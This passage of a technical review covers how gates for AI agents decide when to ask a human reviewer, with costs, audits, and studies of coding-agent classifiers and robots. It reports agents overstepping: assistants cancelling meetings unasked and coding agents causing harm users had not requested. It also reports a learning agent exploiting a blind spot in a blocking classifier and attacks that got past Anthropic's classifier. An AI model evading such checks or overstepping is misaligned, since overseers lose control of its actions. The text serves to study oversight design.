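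For a veto gate, the catch rate is the most expensive thing to learn, because only wrong actions provide evidence about it. If the true catch rate is 80%, measuring it to within ten points at 95% confidence takes about 61 wrong actions. If 4% of database changes are wrong, a developer has to review about 1,500 changes to see that many, which costs about $3,000 at $2 per review. Somebody also has to find out which approved changes were wrong. Inserting 61 deliberately faulty proposals would cost only $122 in reviews, but planted faults may be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

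A team may be able to start with one model for all its reviewers. In the English mammography data, CoDoC improved detection, reduced false alarms, or did both for every individual reader, including those whose decisions it had not been trained on. However, radiologists in a national screening program have similar training, so a team of engineers with different specialties may need separate models sooner.

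### From giving an answer to judging a proposal

Unlike the humans in these deferral experiments, the reviewer behind a veto gate sees the agent's proposal before deciding, which can affect their judgement. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini note in *Calibrating Reliance* that clinicians often trust AI second opinions too much or too little. Mozannar and colleagues favour deferral partly because of evidence that people rely too heavily on wrong AI advice, and a veto gate exposes reviewers to that same risk.

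A human who is right on 99% of type C cases when working alone may therefore catch far fewer than 99% of the system's mistakes on them. To learn *s* and *f*, a team needs records of reviewers judging finished proposals under the conditions and time pressure of real use. Records of independent work, like those behind CoDoC, can suggest where reviewers have useful knowledge, but a team can't calculate either rate from them.

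A veto also lets the reviewer block bad actions but not supply good ones that the agent missed, and every false veto blocks a good action. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compares an AI system and an emergency physician at reading chest X-rays. When a report from either one was enough for a finding to count, the pair detected 90.0% of findings and correctly cleared 90.0% of normal results. When both had to report it, they correctly cleared 99.5% but detected only 45.0%. A veto resembles the stricter rule, because an action runs only if the agent proposes it and the reviewer allows it. The X-ray figures are based on the assumption that neither reader influences the other, which we can't assume of an agent and its reviewer.

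The mathematics of deferral still applies if the builder changes the costs. Mozannar and Sontag's general surrogate accepts a separate cost for each option, so a gate could have three outputs: run, block and ask. The costs for each training case would be as follows.

| Decision | Action was wrong | Action was right |
|---|---|---|
| Run | *L* | 0 |
| Block | 0 | *B* |
| Ask, and the reviewer vetoes | *c* | *c* + *B* |
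| Ask, and the reviewer approves | *c* + *L* | *c* |

A gate trained this way would learn the effect of *s* and *f* on each kind of action without estimating them separately. None of the experiments above tested this version.

Joint training, however, is riskier for a veto gate than for deferral. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a classifier trained to complement a human may make many mistakes on the cases it hands over. In deferral this does little damage, because the human answers those cases. With a veto gate, the reviewer would see the agent's worst proposals, and any that the reviewer missed would run. This is another reason to train only the gate.

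Uneven skill can matter as much for vetoes as it did in the three-type example. The next table applies the formula for a fallible reviewer to invented rates, with the same prices as before: $2 for an ask, $500 for a mistake and $20 for a false veto.

| Action | Risk | Catch rate | False veto rate | Harm prevented | Good work lost | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a package | 3% | 15% | 10% | $2.25 | $1.94 | −$1.69 |
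| Change a server setting | 2% | 60% | 5% | $6.00 | $0.98 | $3.02 |
| Email a customer | 1% | 95% | 2% | $4.75 | $0.40 | $2.35 |

A gate that ranked these actions by risk would send the package for review first, although it is the only one of the three where review loses money. The developer can't see inside the package and mostly guesses. The email is a third as risky but well worth reviewing, because the developer knows the customer and will notice a wrong name or a promise the company can't keep.

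Running the package unreviewed still costs $15 on average, and blocking it would cost $19.40 in lost work. A better solution is a different kind of check, such as a scanner. One that caught 80% of bad packages with few false alarms would save almost $12 per install, before subtracting the price of the scanner.

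## Learning from approvals and vetoes during use

The estimates, thresholds and models of skill described so far depend on cases collected for the purpose. A gate in use also gets a label each time it asks for a review, because the reviewer approves or vetoes the action. A gate that learns from these labels can adapt to one team's habits and follow them as they change. But the labels cover only the actions the gate asked about, and some come from reviewers who didn't look at the action.

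### Imitating a person who blocks actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a program learn to play Atari games. The person blocked any move that would cause an outcome the researchers had chosen to treat as a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. After about four hours, the researchers trained an image classifier on the blocked and unblocked moves, and the classifier did the blocking from then on.

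In Pong and Space Invaders, the classifier stopped every catastrophe. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier Road Runner classifier had done much worse. The program could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying an easy stretch. After 16 million frames of trial and error, it found a spot in the top right corner of the screen where the classifier failed to detect the danger, and it died almost as often as it would have with no blocking. Saunders and colleagues then spent twenty minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames. After they retrained the classifier, the death rate was 20 times lower. An agent whose training rewards it for getting actions past a gate could find gaps in the same way, without any intent to deceive.

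The paper also gives a formula for the human time needed:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the catastrophe, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples would then have taken about 110 days. Vetoes of a good agent are slow to collect for the same reason. If a developer needs 20 seconds to review each proposal and one proposal in 10,000 deserves a veto, collecting 120 examples takes about 6,700 hours, or more than three working years.

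Robotics researchers are now automating more of the overseer's job. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an agent that decides when to interrupt a robot, what to do instead and when to hand control back. The agent learns alongside the robot, and a human can still take over as a backstop.

### Rules learned from users' answers

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes an early cautionary example of learning from users' answers. Electric Elves was a group of software assistants that rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch for researchers at the University of Southern California. For each decision, an assistant recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should decide such cases alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees (branching sequences of simple tests),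 one to predict the user's choice and the other to determine whether to ask.

The assistants did well in early tests, but would wait indefinitely for a user who didn't answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted on its own. Once the assistants were running around the clock, one cancelled its user's meeting with the division director because it had over-generalized from a few examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit expired. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, following a rule it had learned.

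Neither tree took account of how much harm a decision could do, so cancelling on the director counted the same as any other cancellation. The time limit made things worse by forcing the assistant to act alone in the cases that the second tree had assigned to a human. Scerri and colleagues thought the trees might eventually have learned all the exceptions, but only from a very large amount of data. They switched to a method that explicitly weighs the possible harm, and let users forbid particular actions.

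### A model of the supervisor's tolerance

Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, proposes a gate for tool-using agents that updates after every answer. It treats the supervisor's tolerance as an unknown function *f*. The input *x* combines the proposed action (the tool, its arguments and its target) with the context, such as the task and the history of the session. The link between tolerance and answers is

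P(approve | *x*) = Φ(*f*(*x*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. A tolerance of 0 means a 50% chance of approval, 1 means 84% and −1 means 16%.

The gate doesn't know *f*, so it starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. Each answer shifts this distribution. For a new action, the gate then has a best guess *μ* of the tolerance and a variance *σ*² that shows how unsure the guess is. It combines them into one predicted probability of approval:

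*p* = Φ(*μ* / √(1 + *σ*²))

Suppose the best guess is 1.5. If the gate has data on many similar actions and the variance is 0.25, the predicted chance of approval is 91%. If it has data on only a few and the variance is 3, the prediction falls to 77%.

The gate decides by comparing the prediction with two cut-offs. It runs the action if the prediction is above the upper cut-off, blocks it if the prediction is below the lower one, and asks the human if it is in between. With cut-offs of 10% and 90%, the gate would run the familiar action and ask about the unfamiliar one, even though its best guess of the tolerance is the same for both.

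The more similar two cases are, the more an answer about one counts toward the other. For example, an approval to write a file in a project's source folder also counts in favor of writing to its test folder, and a veto on deleting a database table counts against emptying one. Ou calculates similarity by multiplying scores for the action, the context and the time. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give an overall similarity of about 0.5, so an answer about one action counts substantially toward the other. If the tools have little in common and the action score is 0.1 instead, the product is below 0.06. A tool with no history starts in the ask band.

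The time score makes the gate give older answers less weight. It equals e^(−*d*/λ) for two decisions *d* steps apart, where λ sets how slowly the score decays. With λ at 500 decisions, an answer from 500 decisions ago has a time score of 0.37 and one from 1,500 ago has 0.05. This weighting helps when a supervisor grows more relaxed or a project becomes more sensitive.

Ou's model predicts whether the supervisor will approve an action, which is not always the same as whether the action is right. It also applies the same two cut-offs to every kind of action, so it accounts for the stakes only as far as the supervisor's answers reflect them.

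### The simulated supervisor

Ou tested the gate on a simulated supervisor who judged 18 tools across eight levels of sensitivity and seven kinds of task. The supervisor became more trusting over time, then abruptly lost that trust at decision 750. Ou ran the simulation with six random seeds, for 1,500 decisions each. The first 560 decisions were for learning, the next 490 for validation and the last 450 for a final test. For comparison, Ou ran a second gate that learned about each tool separately.

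| | Ou's gate, validation | Ou's gate, final test | Separate tools, validation | Separate tools, final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided without asking | 68% | 64% | 100% | 93% |
| Correct among those | 97.3% | 99.7% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| Wrongly allowed | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

The last row shows that the comparison gate wrongly allowed few actions, so most of its mistakes in the second row must have been blocks on actions the supervisor would have approved. Sharing evidence between similar actions mainly prevented these unnecessary blocks and made a much smaller difference to safety.

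Ou's gate was impressive at sharing what it learned between similar commands. Neither gate had ever asked about writing a file to a test folder, but Ou's gate handled it correctly 98.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the comparison gate. The spread in the comparison gate's results suggests that it was always right in four runs and always wrong in two. However, the simulated supervisor's tolerance depended largely on attributes such as reversibility and sensitivity, which Ou's gate also used to score similarity. A real developer may object to a command for reasons that no attribute records.

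Ou counts 508 questions over the last 940 decisions, 46% fewer than a gate that always asks. This excludes the learning phase, when the gate asks a lot by design. The count is hard to reconcile with the table, whose rates imply about 315 questions. By either figure, the gate asked more often than Ou's goal of 10–15% of actions.

Ou expects the share of automatic approvals to rise without any threshold tuning, but the experiment still required Ou to set the two cut-offs manually, using the validation decisions and a cap on wrongly allowed actions. No humans took part, and Ou notes that no public dataset follows one supervisor's decisions as their tolerance changes.

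The most useful result is that Ou's gate did not learn better by asking where it was least sure than by asking at random. With the same number of questions, it judged borderline actions correctly 76.5% of the time when it asked in its uncertain band and 78.4% when it asked at random. In a further test with five seeds and a supervisor whose standards never changed abruptly, the figures were 80.6% and 83.9%. These gaps are small and noisy, but asking at random did better in both comparisons.

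According to Ou, once the gate's estimate for a type of action is confident enough, the gate stops asking and so gets no answers that could correct a mistake. Forgetting should eventually help, since an estimate with no recent support drifts back toward its starting value, at which the gate asks. In the simulation, this apparently happened too slowly to matter. Asking where approval is in doubt can still be a sensible way to protect the user, but a gate also needs to ask some questions solely to check its confident estimates.

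### Adjusting only the threshold

A simpler system can keep its risk estimate fixed and learn only the threshold. *NPO* (Gaikwad and Doke, 2025) describes software that recommends repairs to data-center networks. It shows an operator a recommendation if the score exceeds the current threshold, and the operator can like the recommendation or override it. The software chooses among five thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.9, by Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning which of several options works best. Suppose the 0.7 threshold has earned 18 likes and two overrides, and the 0.9 threshold three likes and no overrides. For each threshold, the software randomly draws a success rate that is plausible given its record, then uses the threshold with the higher draw. The 0.9 threshold has little history, so its plausible range is wide and the software continues to try it.

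This rule measures success only from feedback on recommendations that the operator sees, so it doesn't penalize a high threshold that hides many good ones. A veto gate that copied the rule and counted approvals as successes would learn to ask about actions that the reviewer is certain to approve. If it counted vetoes as successes instead, it would ask only about blatant mistakes. Neither version would penalize the gate for running a harmful action without asking. In Gaikwad and Doke's simulations, the reward that guided the threshold could rise while agreement with the operator fell, unless the system also retrained on overrides.

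Real use provided little evidence to learn from. Operators overrode the software 16 times in twelve months, on less than 1% of recommendations. That averages about three overrides for each of the five thresholds, far too few to tell the thresholds apart. The published learning curves come from simulation. The method also assumes that operators' feedback is trustworthy.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove how fast thresholds can be learned in a related setting. A human makes every decision after seeing how confident an AI system is, and must learn how confident the system should be before following it. They measure regret, the total benefit lost compared with the best possible policy. Without further assumptions, regret over *T* decisions can grow at least as fast as √(*HBT*), where *H* and *B* are the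 numbers of confidence levels that the human and the system use.

The problem gets easier if the outcome becomes more likely as either the human's or the system's confidence rises. The best policy then sets one threshold on the system's confidence for each level of the human's, and regret grows no faster than about √(*HT* log *T*). This bound no longer depends on how many confidence levels the system uses. With four times as many decisions, total regret roughly doubles, so the average per decision roughly halves. On recorded decisions from two experiments with human participants, methods that used this structure learned faster than one that treated every combination of confidence levels separately, in all but one of eight groups and tasks.

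These proofs assume that the true outcome becomes visible whatever the human decides. Each outcome then shows how every possible threshold would have performed. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give lending as an exception, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A veto gate has the same problem with vetoed actions, and the human also gives no verdict on actions the system doesn't ask about.

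### Checking the actions nobody saw

Suppose a gate learns that its developer always approves deletions of cached files, so it stops asking. A month later, another team starts keeping its only copy of some test results in the same folder. The developer would now veto the deletion, but because the gate never asks, its record still contains only approvals, and more data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.

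A large enough random audit will show how often the gate lets through actions that a reviewer would have vetoed. Suppose the gate let 10,000 actions run without review last month. The team picks 200 of them at random and shows them to a reviewer, who would have vetoed one. The estimated veto rate is 1 in 200, or about 50 of the 10,000 actions. At $2 per review, the audit costs $400.

The estimate is rough. With one veto in 200, the 95% confidence range runs from about 1 to 275 vetoes in the full 10,000. There may be more wrong actions than vetoes, since reviewers miss some. If this reviewer catches 80% of mistakes and never objects to a sound action, 50 expected vetoes mean about 63 wrong actions. But the estimate rests on a single veto, which could itself be a mistake, so someone should look closely at any action the reviewer rejects.

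An audit can also sample doubtful cases at a higher rate. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 actions had risk estimates just below the threshold and 9,000 were far below it. If the team checks 100 from each group, each veto gets a weight of 10 in the first group and 90 in the second. Three vetoes in the first group and none in the second would suggest about 30 in total. But finding no vetoes in 100 checks is also compatible with up to about 270 among the 9,000, so the team shouldn't neglect the lower-risk group. The weights are valid only if every action has some chance of selection and the gate records that chance.

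Reviewers can audit actions after they have run, which delays nobody and may let them see the result. For actions that are hard to undo, it is better to do the audit beforehand by asking the reviewer to approve or veto the action. The gate should also show reviewers a sample of the actions it blocked, because it otherwise gets no verdict on those.

Repeated audits can detect drift, though slowly. Suppose an audit of 200 checks finds one veto on average, and the true rate then quadruples, so that the next audit finds four on average. If the team raises an alarm at four or more vetoes, any one audit will miss the change 43% of the time, and about one audit in 50 will raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. A team can shorten the delay by auditing more heavily after a known change, such as a new model, instead of waiting for the audit results to change.

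### Approvals from people who didn't look

The gate treats an approval as evidence that the reviewer found the action acceptable, but reviewers who are busy or tired of prompts may approve without reading. Suppose a certain kind of command is wrong 10% of the time, and a reviewer reads only one prompt in five but catches every mistake in those they read. This reviewer approves 98% of the commands, while one who read every prompt would approve 90%. A gate that runs commands without asking when the predicted approval rate is above 95% would keep asking the attentive reviewer but stop asking the inattentive one. The inattentive reviewer then can't correct the gate's estimate by vetoing mistakes, even on days when they are paying attention.

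A gate can allow for this by updating its risk estimate according to how good the reviewer is. If the reviewer approves, the new estimate is

*h*(1 − *s*) / [*h*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)]

where *s* is the catch rate and *f* the false veto rate, as before. Take an action with an estimated risk of 10% and a reviewer who catches 80% of wrong actions and refuses 5% of right ones. An approval lowers the risk to 2.3%, and a veto raises it to 64%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, an approval lowers it to just 9.2%. Ten such approvals in a row are also weaker than they appear, because a reviewer who can't recognize a flaw will miss it every time.

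The reviewer's catch rate can drift, and the team can't detect this from the veto record alone. Suppose 5% of actions are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of them with no false vetoes, so the reviewer vetoes 4% of actions. If the veto rate drops to 2%, the agent may be making half as many mistakes, or the reviewer's catch rate may have fallen to 40%. The team can safely relax the gate only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, the team needs planted faults, a second reviewer or data on outcomes.

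Rechecking old labels can also help. In Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues found some of their labeling errors by looking at frames where the trained classifier disagreed with the human. A team could send a second reviewer the approvals that its gate most strongly predicted would be vetoes. This would take longer than twenty minutes because a harmful shell command may look much like a harmless one, whereas anyone can see when Road Runner is about to touch the Coyote. It would also miss any labeling mistakes that the gate has learned to reproduce.

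### Predicting permissions on real phones

The best field evidence on predicting approvals comes from a phone study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017). Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified the Android phones of 131 people to record apps' requests for sensitive data such as location and text messages. Apps made about one request every six seconds, too many to ask the user about each, so once a day the phone picked a recent request at random, favoring common types, and asked whether the user would have allowed it. This is close to a permanent random audit. Participants gave 4,224 answers and wanted to deny 60% of the requests.

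The researchers used these answers to test the rule phones were then adopting, which was to ask the user the first time an app requested a type of data and reuse that answer from then on. The rule matched people's later answers about 84% of the time. The researchers' own system predicted each answer from the context and the user's past decisions, and asked the user when its confidence was low. The paper gives two figures for its accuracy, 95% and 96.8%.

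Users' past answers improved the predictions most. A model given the context of the request and the user's identity was right 83.7% of the time. Replacing the user's identity with phone habits, such as how they locked the screen, raised accuracy only to 83.9%, while replacing it with the user's record of denials in similar situations raised it to 92.2%.

That average combines two very different groups. About half of the participants allowed or denied nearly everything, and the model predicted 99.2% of their answers correctly. The rest took the situation into account, such as whether they were using the app when it made the request. Their answers carried more information, but the model predicted 75.5% of them correctly.

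Wijesekera and colleagues object to an earlier study that discarded cases where a user denied a request and later allowed the same one. Such reversals happen nearly half the time in real use, and often reflect a change in circumstances. A builder who removes them as noise would make the gate look more accurate but lose evidence of when context matters. A weakness of their own phone study is that participants knew their answers had no effect. Denying a request therefore had no consequences for them, whereas vetoing a coding agent's command delays the work. The later study of AI agents by Wu and colleagues has the same weakness because it used a fictional assistant.

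Coding agents can also ask once and remember the answer. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or switched off permission prompts. About 48% have written standing rules that allow any shell command, or that let the agent run programs that can do almost anything. A single approval given for convenience can therefore let the agent take the actions that most need review without asking.

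### Classifiers that replace the prompt

The makers of coding agents have mostly responded by replacing the human reviewer rather than learning each user's tolerance. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them within the project need no check, and a classifier judges other actions against a written policy that users can edit. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. The user is notified only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, unless the agent asks sooner.

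The classifier works in two passes. Anthropic reports that the quick first pass blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A slower second pass reconsiders the blocked actions, which results in the overall rates given earlier of 0.4% false blocks and 17% misses. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second pass prevents about 780 false blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. This is reasonable when a false block makes the agent retry once and the danger is moderate, but not when the action could destroy a customer database.

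In some of its misses, this classifier also wrongly treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent for the new one. The same over-generalization led to the cancelled meeting with the division director.

Builders can also learn from attacks, which, unlike approvals, show what the gate allows by mistake. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic used them to improve it, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

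Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is weaker than it looks because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence about the value of adding human review to the classifier. The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

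OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex works. Sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review* changes only the reviewer and leaves the sandbox and the approval policy the same. The rule for when to ask is therefore still set by hand.

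Replacing the reviewer also reduces the number of human verdicts. Anthropic drew its 52 real cases from sessions where an employee had denied an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Its employees now use auto mode by default, so they see fewer prompts and have fewer chances to deny an action. More of the future test cases will have to come from audits, incident reports and paid attackers.

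## Learning when to ask in tasks of many steps

The gates described so far judge one action at a time, but an agent's actions usually depend on each other. A mistake in the first step may do no damage until the fifth. Waiting to ask can help, because a later step may reveal whether an early guess was right. One question can also settle several later steps if they all rest on the same guess. A gate that ignores these links can ask too late or unnecessarily.

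### Asking as one of the agent's actions

Suppose a coding agent has to process a customer list with dates such as 03/04/2025. It assumes that the day comes first, and there is a 10% chance that this is wrong. It then writes a conversion script, uses the script to prepare a set of reports, and emails the reports to customers. If the assumption is wrong, the first two steps each waste $15 of work and the third does $5,000 of damage. A question to a perfect reviewer costs $2. (These figures are illustrative.)

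A gate that evaluates each step separately compares $2 with that step's own expected harm, which is $1.50 for the script, $1.50 for the reports and $500 for the emails. So it asks only before the emails, when there is already a 10% chance that $30 of work needs redoing.

| When the agent asks | Cost of asking | Expected rework or damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the script | $2 | $0 | $2.00 |
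| Before the reports | $2 | $1.50 | $3.50 |
| Before the emails | $2 | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| Never | $0 | $503 | $503 |

The gate prevents the disaster at a cost of $5, but a $2 question at the start would have settled all three steps. With ten preparatory steps instead of two, asking late would cost $17.

Reinforcement learning can avoid this, because it trains an agent to earn the highest total reward over a whole task. The builder adds "ask" to the agent's list of actions and subtracts *c* from the reward whenever the agent uses it. The agent learns a value for each action in each situation, which is the immediate reward plus the highest expected total reward afterwards. Writing the script without asking has a value of −$3.50, because the agent's best option afterwards is to ask before the reports. Asking first has a value of −$2, so the agent does that.

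A gate that judges single steps could reach the same answer by counting all the later damage in the script's harm cost, *L*. But it would then ask too often when waiting brings information. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of coming across a date such as 25/04/2025 while it writes the script, which would show the order of day and month. Starting without asking then costs $1.50 in expected rework plus a 10% chance of still needing the $2 question. The total is $1.70, slightly less than the cost of asking first. To account for this, the gate needs an estimate of what the agent will learn by waiting, which a risk estimate for the current step doesn't include.

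When damage appears later than the mistake that caused it, a gate that learns from incident records can also learn to ask at the wrong step. If someone labels the emails as the wrong action, the gate learns to ask before sending emails rather than two steps earlier, when asking would have helped.

### When to hand over an unfinished answer

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Nadeem Shaikh considers a weaker language model that can hand its task to a stronger one partway through an answer, and works out the value of waiting before handing it over. The weaker model writes its answer in up to *T* steps. After each step, the system updates *b*, its estimated probability that the finished answer will be correct.

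The evidence at each step is a measurement such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next words. The update works on odds. If *b* is 60%, the odds of success are 1.5 to 1. If the latest signal is twice as common in failing answers as in successful ones, the odds halve to 0.75 and *b* falls to 43%. A second such signal lowers it to 27%. In logarithms, the update is a simple addition:

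new log-odds = old log-odds + log(how common the signal is in successes / how common it is in failures)

The system learns these frequencies from past answers labeled right or wrong. The addition is exact only if the signals are independent of each other among successes and among failures. Shaikh acknowledges that this independence does not hold for real text.

The model has a cost *κ* for each further step, a cost *γ* for handing over and a cost *L* for a wrong final answer. The stronger model is right with probability *q*. At the last step, keeping the answer costs (1 − *b*)*L* on average and handing over costs *γ* + (1 − *q*)*L*, so handing over is cheaper when

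*b* < *q* − *γ*/*L*

If the stronger model is never wrong, this is the earlier threshold for a perfect reviewer, with *γ* in place of *c*. In Shaikh's simulation *q* is 0.90, *γ* is 0.15 and *L* is 1, so the final cut-off is 0.75.

If the only choice at an earlier step were to hand over now or finish the answer, the cut-off would be higher by (*T* − *t*)*κ*/*L*, the penalty for the remaining steps divided by the penalty for a mistake. With 40 steps and a penalty of 0.002 for each, it would start at about 0.83 and fall to 0.75. In the simulation, this rule handed over 62% of tasks after a single signal, because the weaker model started with only a 60% chance of success.

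The rule makes the system decide too early, because the system can also continue for one more step and then decide. Shaikh finds the best policy by working backward from the last step, which gives a separate cut-off for each step. In the simulation, the cut-off rises slowly from 0.02 to 0.08, then jumps to 0.75 at the end. Taking another step has so little downside that the system should keep collecting evidence unless the answer looks almost hopeless.

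When Shaikh made the penalty for each step ten times as large, the cut-off stayed near 1 for the first 20 steps, fell to about 0.20 and then rose to 0.30. The penalty for writing a full answer would then be 0.8, while the penalty for handing over would be 0.25, including the stronger model's mistakes. The best cut-off can therefore rise or fall as a task goes on, and Shaikh has withdrawn an earlier claim that it always rises.

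In the simulation, the varying cut-off was only slightly more accurate than a well-chosen constant one (96.0% versus 95.8%) for the same amount of computation. A team could reasonably start with a constant cut-off.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Shaikh also limits how much a system can lose by using a wrong estimate of *b*. The system makes the wrong choice only if the cut-off lies between the estimate and the true probability. The true probability is then no further from the cut-off than it is from the estimate. If the two choices cost the same at the cut-off, each percentage point away from it changes the difference between them by 1% of *L*. The average excess cost is therefore at most

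*L* × the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities

If a mistake costs $500 and the estimates are off by five percentage points on average, errors in the estimates add at most $25 per decision on average. But this limit applies only when the cut-off is set where finishing and handing over cost the same. Shaikh corrected an earlier version that claimed it for every cut-off. With the simulation's costs and a badly placed cut-off of 0.50, a true probability of 0.49 and an estimate of 0.51 lead to an excess cost of 0.26, while the limit would be 0.02. The limit also compares only finishing with handing over now, so it omits any loss from ignoring the value of waiting.

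Confident mistakes do the most damage. When Shaikh gave 30% of the simulated failures the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, so the system asked for help less often even though it was making more mistakes.

### A small test with coding models

Shaikh tried the method on 257 short Python tasks. A Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to a version with 7 billion, and automatic tests checked the answers. Alone, the smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%.

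One policy handed over a task as soon as *b* fell below a cut-off. The other let the smaller model finish every answer, then handed over the ones with the lowest confidence. The first policy generated 30% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than the second to reach 75% accuracy. With a cut-off of 0.5, it handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and 74.7% of the final answers were right. Handing over the same share at random would have given about 69%, so the estimate helped to choose which tasks to hand over.

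The test also exposed a weakness in the theory. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed, or 56%, because hard tasks tend to be hard for both. A builder who set *q* to the overall success rate of 81% would expect too much from a handover. Setting *q* to a human reviewer's average accuracy would lead to the same mistake.

The test used a constant cut-off, so it provides no evidence about the step-by-step schedule. It also covered only one pair of models, one set of tasks and one run. The token count weights both models' tokens equally, although the larger model has nearly five times as many parameters. Stopping early also means relying on a less accurate estimate, which was no better than chance at the start of an answer (AUROC of 0.51) and reached 0.76 only at the end.

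A veto gate can use the running estimate to let small signs of trouble add up over a session, instead of judging each command afresh. The trade-off between asking now and learning more also applies to human reviewers. But waiting is riskier for a veto gate, because an agent that edits files and sends messages can do harm at every step, while a half-written answer harms nobody. A handover in Shaikh's model is also final, whereas a developer can answer a question, return the work to the agent and answer another question later. A late question may take longer to answer, because the developer has to read what the agent has done so far.

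### Robots that call a human

Robotics researchers have studied repeated requests for help. In interactive imitation learning, a person occasionally takes over the controls and the robot learns to copy what the person did. Each takeover protects the robot and gives it new examples. In some systems the person watches throughout and decides when to step in, while in others the robot decides when to call, so the person can do something else until then.

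A common gate of this kind calls for help when several trained copies of the robot's controller disagree. This detects unfamiliar situations, which are not always dangerous. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, point out that uncertainty may be low in dangerous regions after the robot has visited them a few times. In their driving example, the gate was unlikely to call for help at a moment when the car was heading in the wrong direction. Another gate, which imitated people's past decisions to step in, called for help when the car was safe, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

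Disagreement can also trigger needless requests for help. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show a disagreement gate with a fixed cut-off asking for help on a curve the car can already handle. A coding agent could have both problems. It may have run a deployment command fifty times, so the command is familiar, and still take the website down the next time it runs it.

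### Setting a budget for calls

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, add an estimate of risk to the test for unfamiliarity. They note that some familiar situations always require precision, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth. Their robot learns to estimate its chance of completing the task from its current position, and the risk is 1 minus that estimate. The estimate for each step depends on the estimate for the next one, so a likely failure raises the risk at earlier steps too. The robot calls a human if either the disagreement or the risk is above its threshold.

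The user chooses a budget, such as calls at 1% of steps, and the system sets each threshold so that 1% of the situations the robot has already visited exceed it. Because either test can trigger a call, the total can be almost twice the budget. In a simulated task where the robot threads a ring over a peg, unfamiliarity triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

After 10,000 training steps, the robot completed the ring task without help in 73 of 100 attempts. Without either the risk test or the unfamiliarity test, it succeeded in 49. When a person watched and decided when to step in, it succeeded in 57. With help available after training, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts.

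Hoque and colleagues also had ten people play a card-matching game while supervising three simulated robots. The table compares ThriftyDAgger with two earlier methods, which call the human when they predict that the robot's action will differ from the human's.

| Method | Calls for help | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
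| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The study is small, but it measures how much of their own work people get done between interruptions, which most research on gates leaves out.

Fewer calls don't always mean less work. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

number of calls × (time to switch tasks + time spent helping)

When one supervisor trained a single robot on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger made 0.88 calls per attempt and needed 43.6 human actions, while LazyDAgger made 1.46 calls and needed 13.2 actions. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger burdened the supervisor less only if each switch took at least as long as about 52 robot steps, in a task that lasted at most 175. A switch that long may be realistic for a developer concentrating on other work, but not for someone already watching the screen.

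### Learning when a person would step in

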